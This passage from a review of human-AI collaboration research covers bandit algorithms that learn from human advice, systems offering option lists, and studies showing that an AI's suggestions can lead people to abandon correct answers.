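In the simulations there were four actions that succeeded or failed, and 50 rounds. Always playing the best action would give 40 successes on average. Chan and colleagues trained one robot for each human strategy, and another that assumed a human who picks the best action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. That is exactly the expert with q = 0.9 in HR-Bandit's tests. The table shows how many successes each robot added:

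| How the simulated human chose | Robot that knew the strategy | Robot that assumed q = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best average so far, 10% random | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeat after a success, switch after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each action with the probability that it is best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Optimistic, with noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index (close to optimal) | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Knows the best action, 10% random | +1.46 | +1.46 |

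For four of the five learning strategies, the robot that assumed a fixed human was worse than no robot. But a robot could still help with an inexact model of how the human learns. The robot trained for the strategy in the first row also helped humans who used the strategies in the next three.

The largest gain came from the strategy in the second row. It is a poor strategy for someone playing alone, because it keeps abandoning good actions after a single failure. But the robot can work out every reward from the human's suggestions, because the human repeats the last action only if it succeeded. The robot can then run any bandit algorithm on those rewards. With its help, regret fell from about 7 to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without a robot. A suggestion can be bad advice and still give the robot useful information, as with the last-resort doctor in the previous section.

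HR-Bandit observes the rewards directly and has no model of the human, so it can't make this robot's mistake. But tests with a fixed q can't show how much it would gain from a doctor who is still learning. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan later wrote that the paper would have been much stronger with a simple application to real human data, but acknowledged that modelling a person's learning explicitly is hard.

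### Leaving the last word to the human

Chan's robot and HR-Bandit are both allowed to overrule the human. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) argues that overruling the human isn't reasonable in some settings, including the paper's own medical example. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias study a milder form of control in *I pick you choose* (2022), where the algorithm offers a few actions and the human picks one. For example, a driving app suggests some routes and the driver takes one.

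If the app shows only one route, it makes the choice, and if it shows every route, the driver does. With a list of two or three, the app can sometimes leave out the driver's favourite so that the driver tries something else. *I pick you choose* gives regret bounds for several kinds of human, such as drivers who care more about today's journey than about finding the best route. Its experiments vary the human's aims and the number of options shown. The paper mentions no human participants, so the drivers' behaviour is an assumption here too.

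### When the machine talks people out of a right answer

*Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) shows that contact with an algorithm can make a person's judgement worse. In the study, a person and an AI system exchange lists of possible answers over several rounds, and the researchers want to limit two kinds of error. The system does harm if it leaves out the right answer when the person has it on their list. It fails to help if the right answer is on neither list in the last round.

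The system puts an answer on its list if it gives the answer a high enough probability. For answers that the person has listed, the required probability is 1 − τ. After each problem the truth comes out, and the system updates

τ ← max(0, τ + s × (E − ε))

where E is 1 if it did harm and 0 if not, ε is the user's limit on the rate of harm, and s is a step size. With ε = 0.05 and s = 0.1, one harmful case raises τ by 0.095 and each harmless case lowers it by 0.005. One harmful case therefore balances 19 harmless ones, which keeps the rate near 5%. A second threshold does the same for failures to help.

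Over T problems, the rate of harm is at most ε + (1 + s)/(sT), whatever the person does. For these settings and 333 problems, this bound is 8.3%. Like HR-Bandit's robustness guarantee, this one needs no model of the person, but it covers only the system's lists, not people's final answers. The rate is a share of all problems, so if a person has the right answer half the time, a limit of 5% allows harm in 10% of the cases where harm is possible.

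To see what people do with the lists, Noorani and colleagues recruited 50 participants through Prolific, a platform for online studies, and showed each one 20 pictures. Participants saw each picture for one second and gave a range of three whole numbers for how many triangles, squares or stars it contained. The system had a very noisy copy of the picture. Participants then saw the picture for another half second, looked at the system's list and revised their range. The system replied once more, and they gave a final answer. Participants took the test one after another so that the thresholds could adapt from each person to the next.

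The system had three versions with different limits. In the version with a 5% limit on harm and a 50% limit on failures to help, people who started with the right answer abandoned it 5.1% of the time when the system's list included it and 35.3% when it didn't. In a version with a looser limit on harm, people who started with a wrong answer found the right one 35.8% of the time when the list included it and 6.4% when it didn't.

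Part of these differences may come from the pictures, because a crowded picture is hard for both the system and the person. Picture difficulty is less likely to explain differences between versions, since the researchers assigned people to versions at random, and those differences follow the same pattern. People abandoned right answers more often when the system had a looser limit on harm, and recovered from wrong ones more often when it had a stricter limit on failures to help.

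Noorani and colleagues also ran a larger test on medical diagnosis, but a language model played the doctor. It received a patient's age, sex and first symptoms, while a second model received other clinical evidence. The results were similar, but the instructions made that likely. Noorani and colleagues told the simulated doctor that the other model's suggestions were based on evidence the doctor didn't have, and not to repeat its previous answer stubbornly. Real doctors may be more or less stubborn than the simulated one.

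### Learning how far to trust a machine

In HR-Bandit, the machine learns with advice from a doctor. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies the reverse case, where a person learns with advice from an AI system. The person has to answer yes or no, knows how confident they are, and sees how confident the system is. They learn the right answer after each decision, and over time they can find out when to rely on the system.

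With 4 levels of human confidence and 13 levels of machine confidence, there are 52 combinations, and in general the person has to learn about each one separately. Learning is easier if the two kinds of confidence are aligned, meaning that "yes" never becomes less likely when both go up. The person then needs to learn only one threshold for the machine's confidence at each level of their own, which makes 4 thresholds instead of 52 combinations. Ignoring constants, regret over 10,000 decisions is at least about 721 on some problems without alignment, and at most about 303 with perfect alignment, provided there are few levels of human confidence.

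The tests used records from two studies with people. In one, 703 participants predicted the outcome of a card game. In the other, 471 participants made about 15,000 predictions on four tasks, such as recognizing sarcasm or the period of a painting. In all four groups of the card game and three of the four tasks, algorithms that looked for thresholds had lower regret than one that treated every combination separately, even though alignment was imperfect in each. The exception was guessing people's incomes from census data, where "yes" did not reliably become more likely as the machine's confidence rose.

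Corvelo Benz and colleagues let algorithms learn from records of people's confidence levels, shuffling the records 100 times. The shuffling hid any improvement as participants learned during the study and any decline as they tired. The algorithms were also given the right answer whatever they decided. That doesn't happen in a clinic, and the researchers leave settings like that to future work.

Gao and colleagues' *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback* describes a system that sends each decision to either a human or an algorithm. The system did better than either alone on both synthetic and real human responses. But this test has the same limitation as others that use stored answers, since a recorded response can't depend on what the system did with the previous one.

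### What if the doctor changes?

HR-Bandit's robustness guarantee holds even if the human changes over time, but the benefit of a good doctor is less certain. Suppose, as in the first section, that treatments A and B work for 70% and 50% of patients, and that a doctor new to these drugs improves steadily from q = 0.5 to q = 0.9 over the first 1,000 patients. A clinic that follows this doctor loses about 30 expected successes over those patients, compared with 10 if q had been 0.9 from the start. HR-Bandit asks most of its questions early, so it would rely on this doctor most before the advice has improved.

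HR-Bandit needs less advice over time, which suits a doctor who gets tired over the months. It is hard on a doctor who gets tired during a day, because at the start it may ask about nearly every patient and, unlike the feeding robot, it doesn't account for workload. None of the studies in this section measured fatigue, and their sessions were too short to show much of it. The shape-counting study took a median of about 15 minutes, and the slot-machine study took about 20.

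No algorithm overruled the human participants in this section either. They saw suggestions that contradicted them, then decided for themselves. The closest evidence on how people react to being overruled is the shape-counting study, where people often gave up a right answer that the system had left off its list. HR-Bandit could have a similar effect on a doctor, because its width test can reject a proposal that looks nearly as good as the learner's own choice. A doctor who sees only the rejection may conclude that the treatment is bad and stop proposing it. The learner would have to show the doctor its estimate for the rejected treatment to prevent this.
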